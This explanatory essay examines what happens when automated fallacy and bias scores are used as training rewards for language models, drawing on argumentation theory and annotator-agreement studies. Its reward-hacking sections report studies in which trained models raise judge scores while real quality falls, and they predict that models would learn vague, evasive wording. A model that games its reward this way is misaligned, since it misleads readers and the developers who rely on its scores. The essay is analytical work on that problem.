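# What goes wrong when automated fallacy and bias scores are used to train how language models write

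## How a fallacy or bias score becomes a training reward

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word, which it learns to do from a very large body of existing writing. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to shape how it answers. In much of post-training, the model writes an answer, a rater scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The rater can be a person, a program that checks the answer to a sum, or another language model.

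The reward can also come from software that looks for bad arguments. Such software can label passages that contain fallacies, which are errors in reasoning such as attacking a speaker instead of the speaker's claim. It can also label emotional appeals and slanted wording. A developer who wants a model to argue soundly and write fairly could count the labels and train the model to lower the count. No public study appears to have done this to a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) with a summed fallacy score. The evidence on what a model would learn comes from small experiments that penalized fallacies or rewarded political neutrality, and from training on similar scores for other purposes.

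### The case for such a reward

Models write weak and slanted arguments. In *A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation*, Mouchel, Paul and colleagues (2024) asked several models for short arguments on 100 topics and had GPT-4 look for fallacies. GPT-4 reported them in 21% of ChatGPT's arguments, 38% of Mistral's and 55% of Llama-2's. When the prompt defined fallacies and told the models to avoid them, the rates fell to 14%, 18% and 21%, which suggests that some of the fallacies were avoidable. Those models are now old, and the figures depend on GPT-4's judgement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes models that build arguments to fit a user's beliefs and leave out the evidence against those beliefs.

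People could catch much of this by reading, but training needs far more reading than people can do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so one pass through the questions yields about nine million answers to score. A good automated judge can still be too expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained against a cheap judge because the stronger one cost 20 times as much, and used the stronger one only for periodic checks. A fallacy score is also easier to inspect than a single rating of "quality", because a developer can read the list of labels to see what the training penalizes.

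### From text to labels to a number

Labelling starts from a fallacy taxonomy, a fixed list of named reasoning errors. Mouchel and colleagues used a list of 13. Human annotators read passages and attach a name from the list, either to the whole passage or to a span, the stretch of words where they think the error is. A detector can be a classifier, a program that learns from these labels to label new text, or an LLM judge, a language model that receives the passage with written criteria and answers yes or no to each.

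Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, set out a standard way to turn yes-or-no answers into one number. Each criterion on the list, or rubric, has a weight, positive for something an answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. The formula adds the weights of the wanted features that the judge found to the weights (taken as positive numbers) of the unwanted features that it did not find, and divides by the total weight of the list. If every item on the list is a fault, this reduces to

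reward = 1 − (weight of the faults found ÷ weight of all faults on the list).

In an invented case of river pollution, company documents prove this sentence true: "The plant's owners knew the water was poisoning children, and they kept pumping." A detector could still flag it for emotional appeal because it mentions children, for loaded wording because of "poisoning", and for an attack on character because it accuses the owners of knowing. On a list of ten equally weighted faults, three flags give a reward of 0.7. The sentence "Concerns have been raised about water quality near the facility" may well draw no flags and score 1.0, though it leaves out the owners, what they knew, the children and the continued pumping, and doesn't say that anything is wrong with the water. The company documents affect neither score, because the detector is given only the sentence.

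### From a number to a changed model

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to many prompts. Each answer receives a reward, and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. The best-known early example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. A second network, the reward model, was trained to predict those rankings by giving each output a single score, and reinforcement learning then trained the policy to raise that score. A fallacy detector can supply the rankings in place of the contractors, or it can replace the reward model and score each answer directly.

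Three algorithms come up repeatedly. PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), moves the policy toward higher reward while removing the incentive for large changes in any one update. GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath*, has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. DPO, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), trains on pairs of texts without a separate reward model, making the preferred text more likely relative to the other.

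Suppose the policy writes four answers in the river example, with rewards of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. GRPO subtracts the average, 0.9, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.12. The blunt sentence, with its reward of 0.7, gets −1.6, and the two unflagged answers get +0.8 each. The basic version of GRPO applies an answer's number to every word in it, so it penalizes "water" and "kept pumping", which none of the three flags concerned, as much as "poisoning".

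Training on preference pairs hides the arithmetic but pushes the model in the same direction. Mouchel and colleagues used 1,968 existing arguments as the preferred texts and had ChatGPT write four deliberately fallacious counterparts to each, which gave 7,872 pairs. A developer with a detector could skip this work by scoring any two texts on the same subject and marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. That rule would train the model to prefer the vague sentence about water quality to the documented accusation.

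Training on a score alone can push a policy into odd or repetitive text. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model:

reward = score − β × log(probability of the text under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting model).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers. They also give the exact solution, a policy that assigns each text its starting probability multiplied by e^(score ÷ β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

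In the river example, suppose the starting model writes the blunt sentence ten times as often as the vague one, and β is 0.1. If the vague sentence scores 0.3 higher, the formula multiplies its relative odds by e³, or about 20, so after training it is twice as likely as the blunt one. The penalty limits the change but doesn't alter its direction, because it measures shifts in probability and a stock phrase about "concerns" is already quite probable.

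A better rewrite would be "Test results reached the owners in March, twelve children had lead poisoning by June, and pumping continued until August" (also invented). It might pass the detector with a perfect 1.0, and it would tell the reader more than the original. A defender of fallacy scores can fairly say that the training is meant to produce rewrites like this. But under the formula, two texts with equal scores keep the relative odds they had in the starting model. The reward therefore doesn't favor the specific version over the vague one, which can be written without knowing any of the facts.

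### Where score and goal part

Reward hacking means raising a reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It requires no intent from the policy, because training strengthens whatever behavior raised the reward. Where real improvement is difficult and a shortcut is easy, the shortcut will often raise the reward sooner.

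In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) model a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. They define hacking as training that raises the average bias term while true quality stalls or falls. They added a known bias to a judge, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and trained a small model on the resulting scores. Six of eight runs ended in hacking, which began between step 68 and step 478. It tended to begin earlier when the rewarded quirk already accompanied good answers at the start of training. Six runs is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, hacking could start early with bias scores, because calm wording presumably accompanies careful argument in much ordinary writing.

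The training judge's score and a stronger judge's score usually rise together at first, then diverge. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and graded it throughout training with both a weaker judge, which supplied the reward, and a stronger one. Both scores rose at first, so the training was doing some good. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The stronger judge can also be wrong, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose.

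Mahmoud and colleagues separate two things that can go wrong in such a run, one of which is detector error. When they trained on medical questions with a weak judge, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. Better detectors help a good deal. With a stronger training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the policy's score on an outside medical benchmark continued to improve until the end of training.

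The list may instead be badly designed. Even with the stronger training judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those who didn't preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete by the rubric's standards but less factually correct, relevant and concise. I think this second fault is more serious for the river sentence.

Even a perfect detector of emotional wording would flag "poisoning children", and a list of rhetorical faults doesn't include leaving out who did what.

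A detector can also look accurate but be unsafe to train against. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which the starting model rarely writes bad texts and the judge wrongly rates those texts above good ones. The judge's average error on ordinary samples is small because bad texts are rare, but training on its scores makes them more common. If bad texts start at 1% of the output and training multiplies their odds by 1,000, they end up at 91%. A detector's accuracy on typical prose is therefore limited evidence of its accuracy on the prose a model will write after being trained against it.

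### Reliability and construct validity

Two ideas from psychological testing help define a good score. Reliability means that the same text gets the same label on a second reading or from a second judge. Construct validity is how well a score measures what it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the concept to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, whose field had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Faulty reasoning and bias pose much the same problem. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models in *Measuring what Matters* and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity.

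Part of such evidence is that a score should change only when the thing it names changes. A fallacy score, for example, should rise when the reasoning gets worse, but not because the subject is children's deaths rather than parking fees.

High agreement between detectors does not show that they are correct. Two detectors that flagged every text containing the word "children" would agree perfectly. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) had two LLM judges from different companies label 23,981 texts that other models had written, mostly in response to requests for a fallacy. The judges agreed 97.8% of the time on whether a text contained any fallacy. Kanke points out that this shows the judges are consistent but leaves open whether they are correct. The task was also fairly easy, because about a third of the texts named the fallacy they contained.

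Whether a fallacy or bias score should be used as a training reward depends on five questions, and a failure on an early one carries through to the later ones. Do the labels mark errors in reasoning, or features also found in sound arguments? Do careful readers agree on where the labels apply? Do detectors find what those readers find? Does adding the labels together give a meaningful total? What do models write after training on such totals, or on similar rewards?

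## What argumentation theory says about fallacy labels

Argumentation theorists, who study how people support and challenge claims, have disagreed for half a century about whether fallacy labels identify bad reasoning. Four labels appear on most lists. An *ad hominem* argument (Latin for "to the person") attacks whoever makes a claim. An appeal to authority supports a claim by naming someone who endorses it. A slippery slope argument opposes a step by claiming it will lead to something worse, and an appeal to emotion tries to persuade through pity, fear or another feeling. Sensible people use all four. Lawyers question the motives of witnesses, for example, and patients take a doctor's word. Few theorists now deny that such arguments can be good, but the field still disagrees about what use a label has if it covers both good and bad arguments.

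### Hamblin and the problem of definition

The modern debate dates from Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970), the first full-length scholarly book on the subject since the Middle Ages. Hamblin found the logic textbooks of the time so alike that he called their shared approach the "standard treatment". They gave a traditional list of named errors and defined a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but isn't. An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Hamblin complained that logicians had kept the list but had no theory of fallacy.

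Validity is a poor test of everyday arguments. "The forecast says rain, so take an umbrella" is invalid, because forecasts can be wrong, but nobody would call it a fallacy. Later theorists wrote new definitions, and *A (Modest) Defense of Fallacy Theory* (Aikin, 2016) presents several of them. Ralph Johnson defines a fallacy as a breach of the standards of good argument that occurs often enough to deserve a name. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst define it as a move that threatens the resolution of a dispute. Douglas Walton defines it as the misuse of an argument scheme, a pattern of argument that is often acceptable.

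The definition of a fallacy affects which texts get the label. For example, a union might threaten to strike during pay talks. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst treat a threat as a fallacy if it aims to stop the other side from stating its position. Walton considers threats a normal part of negotiation, according to Deigh's 1995 review of *The Place of Emotion in Argument*. Deigh agrees, but adds that a bare threat isn't an argument and so can't be a fallacious one. A developer who includes "appeal to fear" in a judge's criteria takes a side in this dispute, even if they don't know about it.

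### The Fallacy Fork

In *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious*, Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) argue that fallacy labels face a dilemma, which they call the Fallacy Fork. A definition strict enough to cover only bad reasoning fits few real arguments. If the definition is loosened to fit what people actually say, it also covers reasonable arguments, so the label no longer shows that anything is wrong.

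One of their examples is *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"), the label for inferring that one event caused another because it came first. On a strict reading, the arguer holds that A must have caused B simply because B followed A. This is invalid, but hardly anyone reasons this way. Even people who believe in homeopathy don't think their pills cause everything that happens afterwards. On a looser reading, the arguer holds only that A plausibly caused B. People often make such claims, and they are often right to. Someone who eats a wild mushroom and feels sick a few hours later has good reason to blame the mushroom, but less reason if they are prone to airsickness and their plane has just taken off. A homeopathic patient who credits a pill for recovering from a cold follows the same pattern, but colds usually pass anyway and no known mechanism would let the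 pill work. Whether the inference is reasonable depends on such background facts, which the pattern "B followed A" leaves out.

*Ad hominem* arguments divide in the same way. People rarely claim that a bad person's statements must be false. More often, they suggest that a speaker's interests are a reason for caution, and Boudry and colleagues think this is frequently correct. Readers of a medical study have to trust that the researchers left out no data, so it matters if a drug company pays them. When the psychologist Daryl Bem published apparent evidence of psychic powers, many skeptics were suspicious partly because he was known to be sympathetic to the paranormal. His sympathy did not refute the data, but it justified a closer look, and other researchers then failed to reproduce the results and found serious flaws in the methods.

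Many arguments that people call fallacious are also only implied. A speaker may mention that an opponent is "on the payroll" of a drug company and leave the audience to draw a conclusion. Whoever labels the remark must first decide what argument, if any, the speaker was making. The remark may support a weak conclusion ("so check the figures") but not a strong one ("so the figures are false").

Boudry and colleagues also point out that people on any side of a dispute can use the labels. People who deny climate change accuse scientists of *post hoc* reasoning for attributing warming to carbon emissions, and of appealing to popularity for citing the consensus of expert panels. A detector that matched patterns would flag both arguments as fallacies.

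Boudry later described looking for clear fallacies in real life and mostly finding none. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprinted the passage, in which Boudry adds that students whose professor tells them to look for fallacies will lower their standards until they find some. Prompting a language model to find fallacies is similar to giving students this assignment.

### How far an argument should change a belief

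The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, offer a way to say what the labels miss. They treat an argument as evidence and ask how far it should raise or lower a reader's belief in the conclusion. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. For a claim that someone asserts, it reads

P(claim given assertion) = P(assertion if true) × P(claim) ÷ [P(assertion if true) × P(claim) + P(assertion if false) × (1 − P(claim))].

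Suppose a reader gives a claim a prior probability of 0.5, and an expert then asserts it. The expert would assert the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, so its probability rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If the speaker's probabilities were 0.6 and 0.5 instead, the claim's probability would rise only to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.25), or about 0.55, so the assertion would be very weak evidence.

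Both arguments have the form "this person says so, so it is probably true", so a label based on form would be the same for both. They differ in strength because the expert is 4.5 times as likely to assert the claim if it is true as if it is false, while the other source is only 1.2 times as likely. The prior probability of the claim also matters. If it had been 0.01, the same expert's word would have raised it only to about 0.04.

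Hahn and Oaksford apply the same reasoning to the argument from ignorance, which concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. "This drug is not toxic, because tests found no toxic effects" is such an argument, and its strength depends on the tests. Take a test that wrongly reports toxicity in 5% of safe drugs, and start again from a probability of 0.5. If the test catches 90% of toxic drugs, a clean result raises the probability that the drug is safe to about 0.90. If it catches only 10%, a clean result leaves that probability at about 0.51. (These figures are invented.)

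For slippery slopes, they also consider utility, or how much the feared outcome matters, alongside how likely it is. In their example, a warning that legalizing cocaine will increase heroin use seems stronger than the same warning about cannabis because the outcome seems more likely. A warning that legalizing cannabis will lead people to listen to more reggae is weak even if it is true, since few people would mind.

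In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), Hahn and Oaksford keep the traditional list of fallacies, but as a catalogue of argument forms whose strength depends on their content. Their Bayesian account shows why arguments of one form can range from worthless to convincing, and it measures strength by degree, where a fallacy label gives only a yes or a no. They don't present it as a complete theory of argument. Bayes' theorem doesn't supply the probabilities it needs, and people who disagree about a claim will often disagree about those as well.

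### Critical questions and discussion rules

In Walton's approach, an argument scheme gives its conclusion tentative support, which the listener tests with critical questions. For an appeal to authority, these include whether the topic falls within the authority's field and whether the arguer has quoted the authority correctly. A fallacy charge is justified when the answers undermine that support.

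The conditions can be elaborate. Boudry and colleagues quote Walton's scheme for attacking someone who doesn't practice what they preach. The attack makes the person's argument less plausible if their actions commit them to the opposite view and there is reason to doubt their sincerity, except in special circumstances. Walton's example is a child who rejects a parent's warning about smoking because the parent smokes a pack a day. The parent's smoking is relevant, since someone who believed the warning might be expected to quit. But once the parent explains that they are addicted, the objection loses most of its force.

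In their theory of pragma-dialectics, van Eemeren and Grootendorst set ten rules for an ideal critical discussion, in which two parties try to settle a disagreement on its merits. They count every breach of a rule as a fallacy. One rule forbids the parties to stop each other from stating or questioning a position, and another obliges anyone who states a position to defend it on request. In *The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited* (2023), van Eemeren and Bart Garssen show that one traditional label can cover breaches of several rules. "Appeal to authority", for example, covers three different faults, so applying the label doesn't identify which one occurred. A speaker who says "You can take it from me that every war leads to another war" evades the duty to defend the claim. One who offers only personal qualities as support gives no relevant argument, and one who cites an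 expert in the wrong field misapplies an acceptable argument scheme.

Van Eemeren and Garssen agree with the critics that appearance doesn't distinguish sound moves from fallacious ones, which matters for automated scoring. The verdict also depends on the setting. A lawyer in a criminal trial may properly ask whether a witness is reliable, but the same question would usually be out of place in an academic debate. Boudry and colleagues object that many real arguments don't fit the theory's ideal. Candidates in a televised presidential debate, for example, are trying to win over voters, not to settle their differences with each other. Applying the theory's rules to them would turn many reasonable moves into fallacies, while exempting them would leave the theory unable to assess one of the most familiar kinds of public argument.

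### When an appeal to emotion is legitimate

Emotional appeals are especially important here because detectors often label them separately from errors of logic. In *The Place of Emotion in Argument*, Walton (1992) examines 56 cases from advertising, politics, labor negotiations and ethical disputes, and sorts appeals into those that are reasonable, those that are weak and open to question, and those that are fallacious. Calling an appeal fallacious is a serious charge, and whoever makes it has to support it with evidence from the text and its context.

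Deigh accepts that emotional appeals can be sound but thinks Walton's theory of dialogues is unnecessary to explain why. Often it is enough to ask whether the emotion fits the facts. If people are in real danger, an accurate description will be frightening, and Deigh argues that a description without frightening words would mislead readers about how serious the danger was. On this view, the sentence about poisoned children in the river example uses words that fit the facts, and the bland sentence about "concerns" over water quality is worse even by the standards of logic.

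Emotional appeals can fail in two ways, which Deigh illustrates with a lawyer who asks a court not to send a client to prison. If the lawyer exaggerates the client's illness, the pity is inflated. Illness is relevant because prison is harder on the sick, so the fault is a false statement, and the reasoning from it may be fine. If the lawyer describes the hard lives of the client's ancestors, the pity is misplaced, because the statements may all be true but are irrelevant to whether the client should go to prison. Deigh calls only misplaced pity a fallacy. A reader needs the medical records to detect inflated pity, but misplaced pity is easier to spot from the speech alone if the reader knows what the court is deciding.

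Pragma-dialectics is somewhat stricter. *Fallacies (1)*, a textbook chapter on the discussion rules, counts playing on an audience's feelings as a fallacy when it replaces argument. It also gives the example of a student who protests at a failing mark for a thesis by saying "I've worked on it night and day". Hard work may earn sympathy, but it doesn't show that the thesis is good. Here too the judgement depends on what is at issue, since the same sentence would be a good reason for giving the student a few days off.

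### The case for keeping the labels

Aikin concedes that very few real arguments match the textbook forms but denies that this makes the labels useless. Moral words such as "negligence" also cover varied cases and have unclear boundaries, and people still need them. For Aikin, a plausible charge of fallacy starts an exchange in which the arguer has to answer it, perhaps by supplying missing evidence or clarifying how the reason supports the conclusion. Boudry and colleagues come quite close to this position. They would use what theorists know about fallacies to ask for clarification, but would drop the word "fallacy", which they think mostly intimidates people.

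In *Are Logical Fallacies Useful?* (2017), the science blogger Steven Novella disputes that fallacies are rare. He accepts that the fork exists but argues that most real fallacies fall between its two prongs, because people qualify a bad argument enough to make it sound reasonable while it remains bad. His examples include someone who sees an unexplained light in the sky and concludes that it is an alien spacecraft. He also accuses Boudry of a false continuum, the mistake of denying a difference because no sharp line marks it, such as denying that some people are tall because there is no exact height at which people become tall.

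Boudry replied that defenders claim abundant evidence but give few actual quotations, and asked whether they would also list the link between tobacco and cancer as a *post hoc* fallacy. The reply gives some reason to doubt the label, but it doesn't show that bad causal arguments are rare. Ariel observes in *The Fallacy Guide* that dull invented examples in textbooks may reflect how authors teach rather than how people argue. In Ariel's course at Tel Aviv University, students collect examples from public debate and discuss them in groups, with the context available.

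The best evidence that ordinary people recognize the distinction comes from experiments that van Eemeren and Garssen summarize. Participants read short dialogues and rated one contribution from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). The researchers paired fallacious moves with sound moves that resembled them. Abusive personal attacks averaged 2.91, and acceptable ones 5.29. Fallacious slippery slopes averaged 3.31, and sound ones 5.31. Fallacious appeals to pity averaged 3.86, and sound ones 5.06. Of the 24 types of fallacy tested, only the charge of hypocrisy ("you do it too") scored above the neutral point of 4, at 4.45.

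This result is good evidence for fallacy theory, because people separated good from bad uses of the same kind of move, which would be hard to explain if the difference were imaginary. However, the researchers had written clear-cut cases and placed each in a dialogue. In later experiments they disguised the fallacies, for instance by aiming a personal attack at someone posing as an expert, and participants judged the attacks considerably less harshly.

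David Godden and Frank Zenker defend the idea of fallacies in a way that would suit automated scoring better. According to Paglieri's *Don't worry, be gappy!*, they argue that anyone who rescues an alleged fallacy must add something to the text, such as probabilities or facts about the context. They take the gap this fills to be the mark of the argument's failure. If they are right, a detector could find the fault without knowing the missing facts. Paglieri answers that ordinary arguments leave premises unstated all the time and are usually no weaker for it. The umbrella argument, for example, doesn't mention that forecasts are fairly reliable. A score that treated every such gap as a fault would mainly reward stating premises explicitly.

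### What the text leaves out

The table gives a sound and an unsound example of each of the four labels. The examples are invented, and a detector receives only the quoted words.

| Label | Sound instance | Unsound instance | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to authority | "Professor Lind says the reactor is unsafe, so we should shut it down." Lind is a reactor engineer who has inspected it. | "Professor Moss says the reactor is unsafe, so we should shut it down." Moss is an Egyptologist. | Expertise |
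| *Ad hominem* | "Hale's trial proves little, because the drug's maker pays her." Nobody but Hale has seen the data. | "Ross's trial proves little, because the drug's maker pays her." Independent teams have confirmed the result. | Whether the claim depends on the person's honesty |
| Slippery slope | "If one bar stays open until 3 a.m., the rest will follow." The last two exceptions spread to every bar within a year. | "If one shop stays open until 3 a.m., the rest will follow." Earlier exceptions never spread. | Causal evidence |
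| Appeal to emotion | "Think of the sick children on Mill Street and close the plant." The plant poisoned their water. | "Think of the sick children on Dale Street and close the plant." They caught measles at school. | Whether the emotion fits the facts |

Suppose a detector reads 100 sentences like these, of which 70 are sound. If it sees only the wording, it can't tell the sound arguments from the bad ones. It can flag them all, which penalizes 70 good arguments, or flag none, which misses 30 bad ones. Flagging some at random makes both kinds of error. A larger model with better training labels would have the same problem, because its input would still lack the facts that determine whether each argument is sound. Human annotators who read isolated passages lack these facts too, which probably explains some of their disagreements.

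Most real texts give a detector more context than this. A long article may state the expert's field or describe what happened after earlier exceptions. An LLM judge's training data may also supply facts the text omits, such as a famous physicist's field or that smoking causes cancer, and a developer could let the judge search for others. This information would improve the labels, but the judge would have to check facts as well as rhetoric, which costs more and can introduce new errors. The problem remains worst for claims about obscure people, local events and recent discoveries, which the training data covers least.

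A detector that flags fallacies by pattern would, if used as a training reward, penalize a model for citing any expert, questioning any interested party or warning of any consequence. The model could easily avoid the penalty for citing experts by not mentioning them. Critical questions might make a better basis for a score. A judge could check whether the text identifies the expert's field and gives the expert's evidence, and reward text that does. Someone would still have to verify these details, because a model could write "a leading reactor engineer" instead of "a professor" without having any such expert to cite.

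### Faults that show in the wording

The objection is weaker for a few types of fallacy. Deigh names three that are faulty in any kind of dialogue: affirming the consequent, circular reasoning and equivocation.

Affirming the consequent means arguing from "if P, then Q" and "Q" to "P". "If the plant leaked, the fish would die; the fish died; therefore the plant must have leaked" is invalid whether or not the plant leaked, because something else could have killed the fish. A detector can identify this error from the sentence, but it has to take account of the word "must". Hahn and Oaksford recall earlier work in which Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that many apparent errors of logic are acceptable as reasoning about probabilities. Suppose a leak had a prior probability of 0.3 and would certainly kill the fish, while the fish had a 0.1 probability of dying without one. Finding the fish dead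 would then raise the probability of a leak to about 0.81, so "the plant probably leaked" would be a fair conclusion.

Circular reasoning supports a conclusion with the conclusion itself. The textbook's example is "Racial discrimination is a punishable offense because it's against the law", where the reason nearly repeats the claim. *Escaping The Fallacy Fork?* (Boudry, 2017) defends some circular arguments where nobody has found a starting point outside the circle, such as using past experience to justify learning from experience. Such cases are mostly philosophical, and a short passage that offers its own conclusion as a reason gives the reader no new information.

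Equivocation is changing the meaning of a word partway through an argument, as in "Every law has a lawgiver, and gravity is a law, so gravity has a lawgiver." A competent reader can find this shift in the text as well.

Boudry notes that the only way to settle a charge of "straw man", or misrepresenting an opponent, is to go back to what the opponent actually said. Van Eemeren and Garssen regard misquoting an authority as a fault in every setting. Both faults are definite, and a detector can check for them if it has the original words.

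A developer could restrict a score to faults that show in the wording and trust its labels more, but the score would detect far fewer problems. According to the textbook, invalid reasoning is not the main reason disputes go unresolved. An article can also be slanted without making any formal error, if it leaves out the evidence on one side.

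## How far annotators agree on fallacy and bias labels

People who label fallacies and biased wording often disagree with each other, even after training and long discussion. They agree more often than chance would predict, so the labels aren't arbitrary. But researchers train and test detectors on these labels, so the disagreements carry over into any reward that uses a detector.

### Measuring agreement

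A simple percentage makes agreement look better than it is, because two people who labelled at random would still match some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators read 100 passages. Both flag 20 as fallacious, both clear 60, and each flags 10 that the other clears, so they agree on 80%. But each flags 30% of the passages, and two people flagging at random at that rate would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually call 0.52 "moderate", yet of the 40 passages that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged only half.

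Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. In the example, the annotators disagree on 20% of passages and would disagree on about 42% by chance, so alpha is about 0.53. When annotators mark spans, researchers often use a related measure, gamma, which also compares where the spans begin and end. Values on the three scales are only roughly comparable.

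### Fallacy labels

Annotators tend to agree most when the question is narrow. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for fallacy detectors, collects agreement figures from earlier projects. Habernal and colleagues asked crowd workers to identify only *ad hominem* attacks in a Reddit debating forum. Kappa was 0.79, though agreement was low on which kind of personal attack a comment contained. Sahai and colleagues had annotators look for one fallacy at a time in Reddit discussions, and kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.64 depending on the fallacy. For a set of fallacies in American political debates, Goffredo and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.46 to 0.60. Da San Martino and colleagues had annotators label spans of news articles with 18 propaganda techniques. Gamma was only 0.26 at first. It rose to 0.60 after the annotators reconciled their differences, so the higher figure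 does not measure independent judgement.

Helwe and colleagues merged four existing collections and built a fallacy taxonomy with three levels. The top level records only whether a text is fallacious. The middle level separates appeals to emotion, fallacies of credibility and fallacies of logic, and the bottom level lists more than 20 specific fallacies. They then discarded the old labels and reannotated 200 texts, discussing every fallacious span. This took 130 person-hours.

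When the annotators could defend more than one label for a span, they recorded all of them and counted any one as correct. For example, one text argues that a candidate who won the last New Hampshire primary will also win the next. A reader could call this false causality if they think the first win has no bearing on the second, or causal oversimplification if they think a win helps but other things matter too. Annotators could also list "no fallacy" as an alternative, which made flagging the span optional. Sixty-five spans received at least two alternative labels.

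Four other people then labelled 20 of the texts. Helwe and colleagues graded their labels with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a reader's flags that were right with the share of the listed fallacies that the reader found. The readers averaged 0.75 on the top level, 0.35 on the middle level and 0.19 on specific fallacies, even though the answer key accepted alternatives. When one reader's labels served as the key for the others, the best score was 0.14. The sample is small, and readers had to match a fallacy's location as well as its name. Still, a developer who wants to train a model on the names of specific fallacies has reason to worry, because the four readers rarely reproduced them.

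Ramponi, Daffara and Tonelli (2025), in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation*, tested how far discussion can reduce disagreement. Two expert annotators marked spans in 1,440 Italian social media posts about migration, climate change and public health, using 20 fallacy types. They worked in five rounds of increasing size. After each round they compared their labels, corrected mistakes caused by inattention, and kept disagreements that came from interpreting a post differently. The work took about 380 person-hours.

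The final agreement (gamma) was 0.62 for finding the spans and 0.54 for labelling them. As the rounds went on, the annotators agreed more before discussion, so discussion added less. But agreement after discussion stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 for finding spans and between 0.5 and 0.6 for labelling them. Unfamiliar guidelines probably don't explain this limit, because it hardly changed as the annotators gained experience. One annotator ended with 147 false analogies and the other with 92. They also became less willing to give way in the last round. Ramponi and colleagues attribute this to a finer understanding of fallacies, but the annotators could also have grown attached to their own habits.

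For *COCOLOFA* (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024), 143 crowd workers wrote comments on news articles with help from GPT-4, following instructions to commit one of eight fallacies or none in each comment. Two experts with doctorates in linguistics then labelled 237 of the comments. Kappa between the experts averaged 0.47 on these comments and 0.38 on a sample of real Reddit posts. Most of their disagreements were about whether a comment contained any fallacy, rather than which one. The readers in the *MAFALDA* test seem to have had more trouble naming the fallacy than detecting one, but they had a much longer list to choose from, and random guessing already scored 0.44 on whether a text was fallacious.

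Yeh and colleagues trace the disagreements to three causes. First, datasets define the same label differently, so "appeal to authority" can mean citing a false authority or citing a real one without further evidence. A patient who takes a doctor's word commits the fallacy only under the second definition. Second, experts differ in what rhetoric they accept. One comment on abortion law argued that "The majority's voice should be the guiding light for lawmakers" because that is what democracy means. One expert flagged this as an appeal to authority, while the other thought it a legitimate point about democracy. Third, writers told to commit one fallacy sometimes produced comments in which readers saw a different fallacy or none. The experts judged 12 of the 237 comments to be valid arguments that only resembled fallacies.

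The experts' confidence in their labels averaged 4.5 on a five-point scale, and their wish for more context averaged only 1.6. An annotator's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether a second annotator would agree.

Annotators agree more on some labels than on others. The table compares four fallacy labels that both teams used. A false dilemma presents two options where more exist, and a hasty generalization draws a broad conclusion from an unrepresentative sample.

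| Fallacy | Ramponi and colleagues, Italian posts (gamma) | Yeh and colleagues, news comments (kappa) | Yeh and colleagues, Reddit posts (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery slope | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Appeal to authority | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| False dilemma | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Hasty generalization | 0.50 | 0.21 | −0.03 |

Slippery slope has the highest agreement each time, probably because its form is easy to recognize. But annotators who agree on the form can still label a sound warning as a fallacy.

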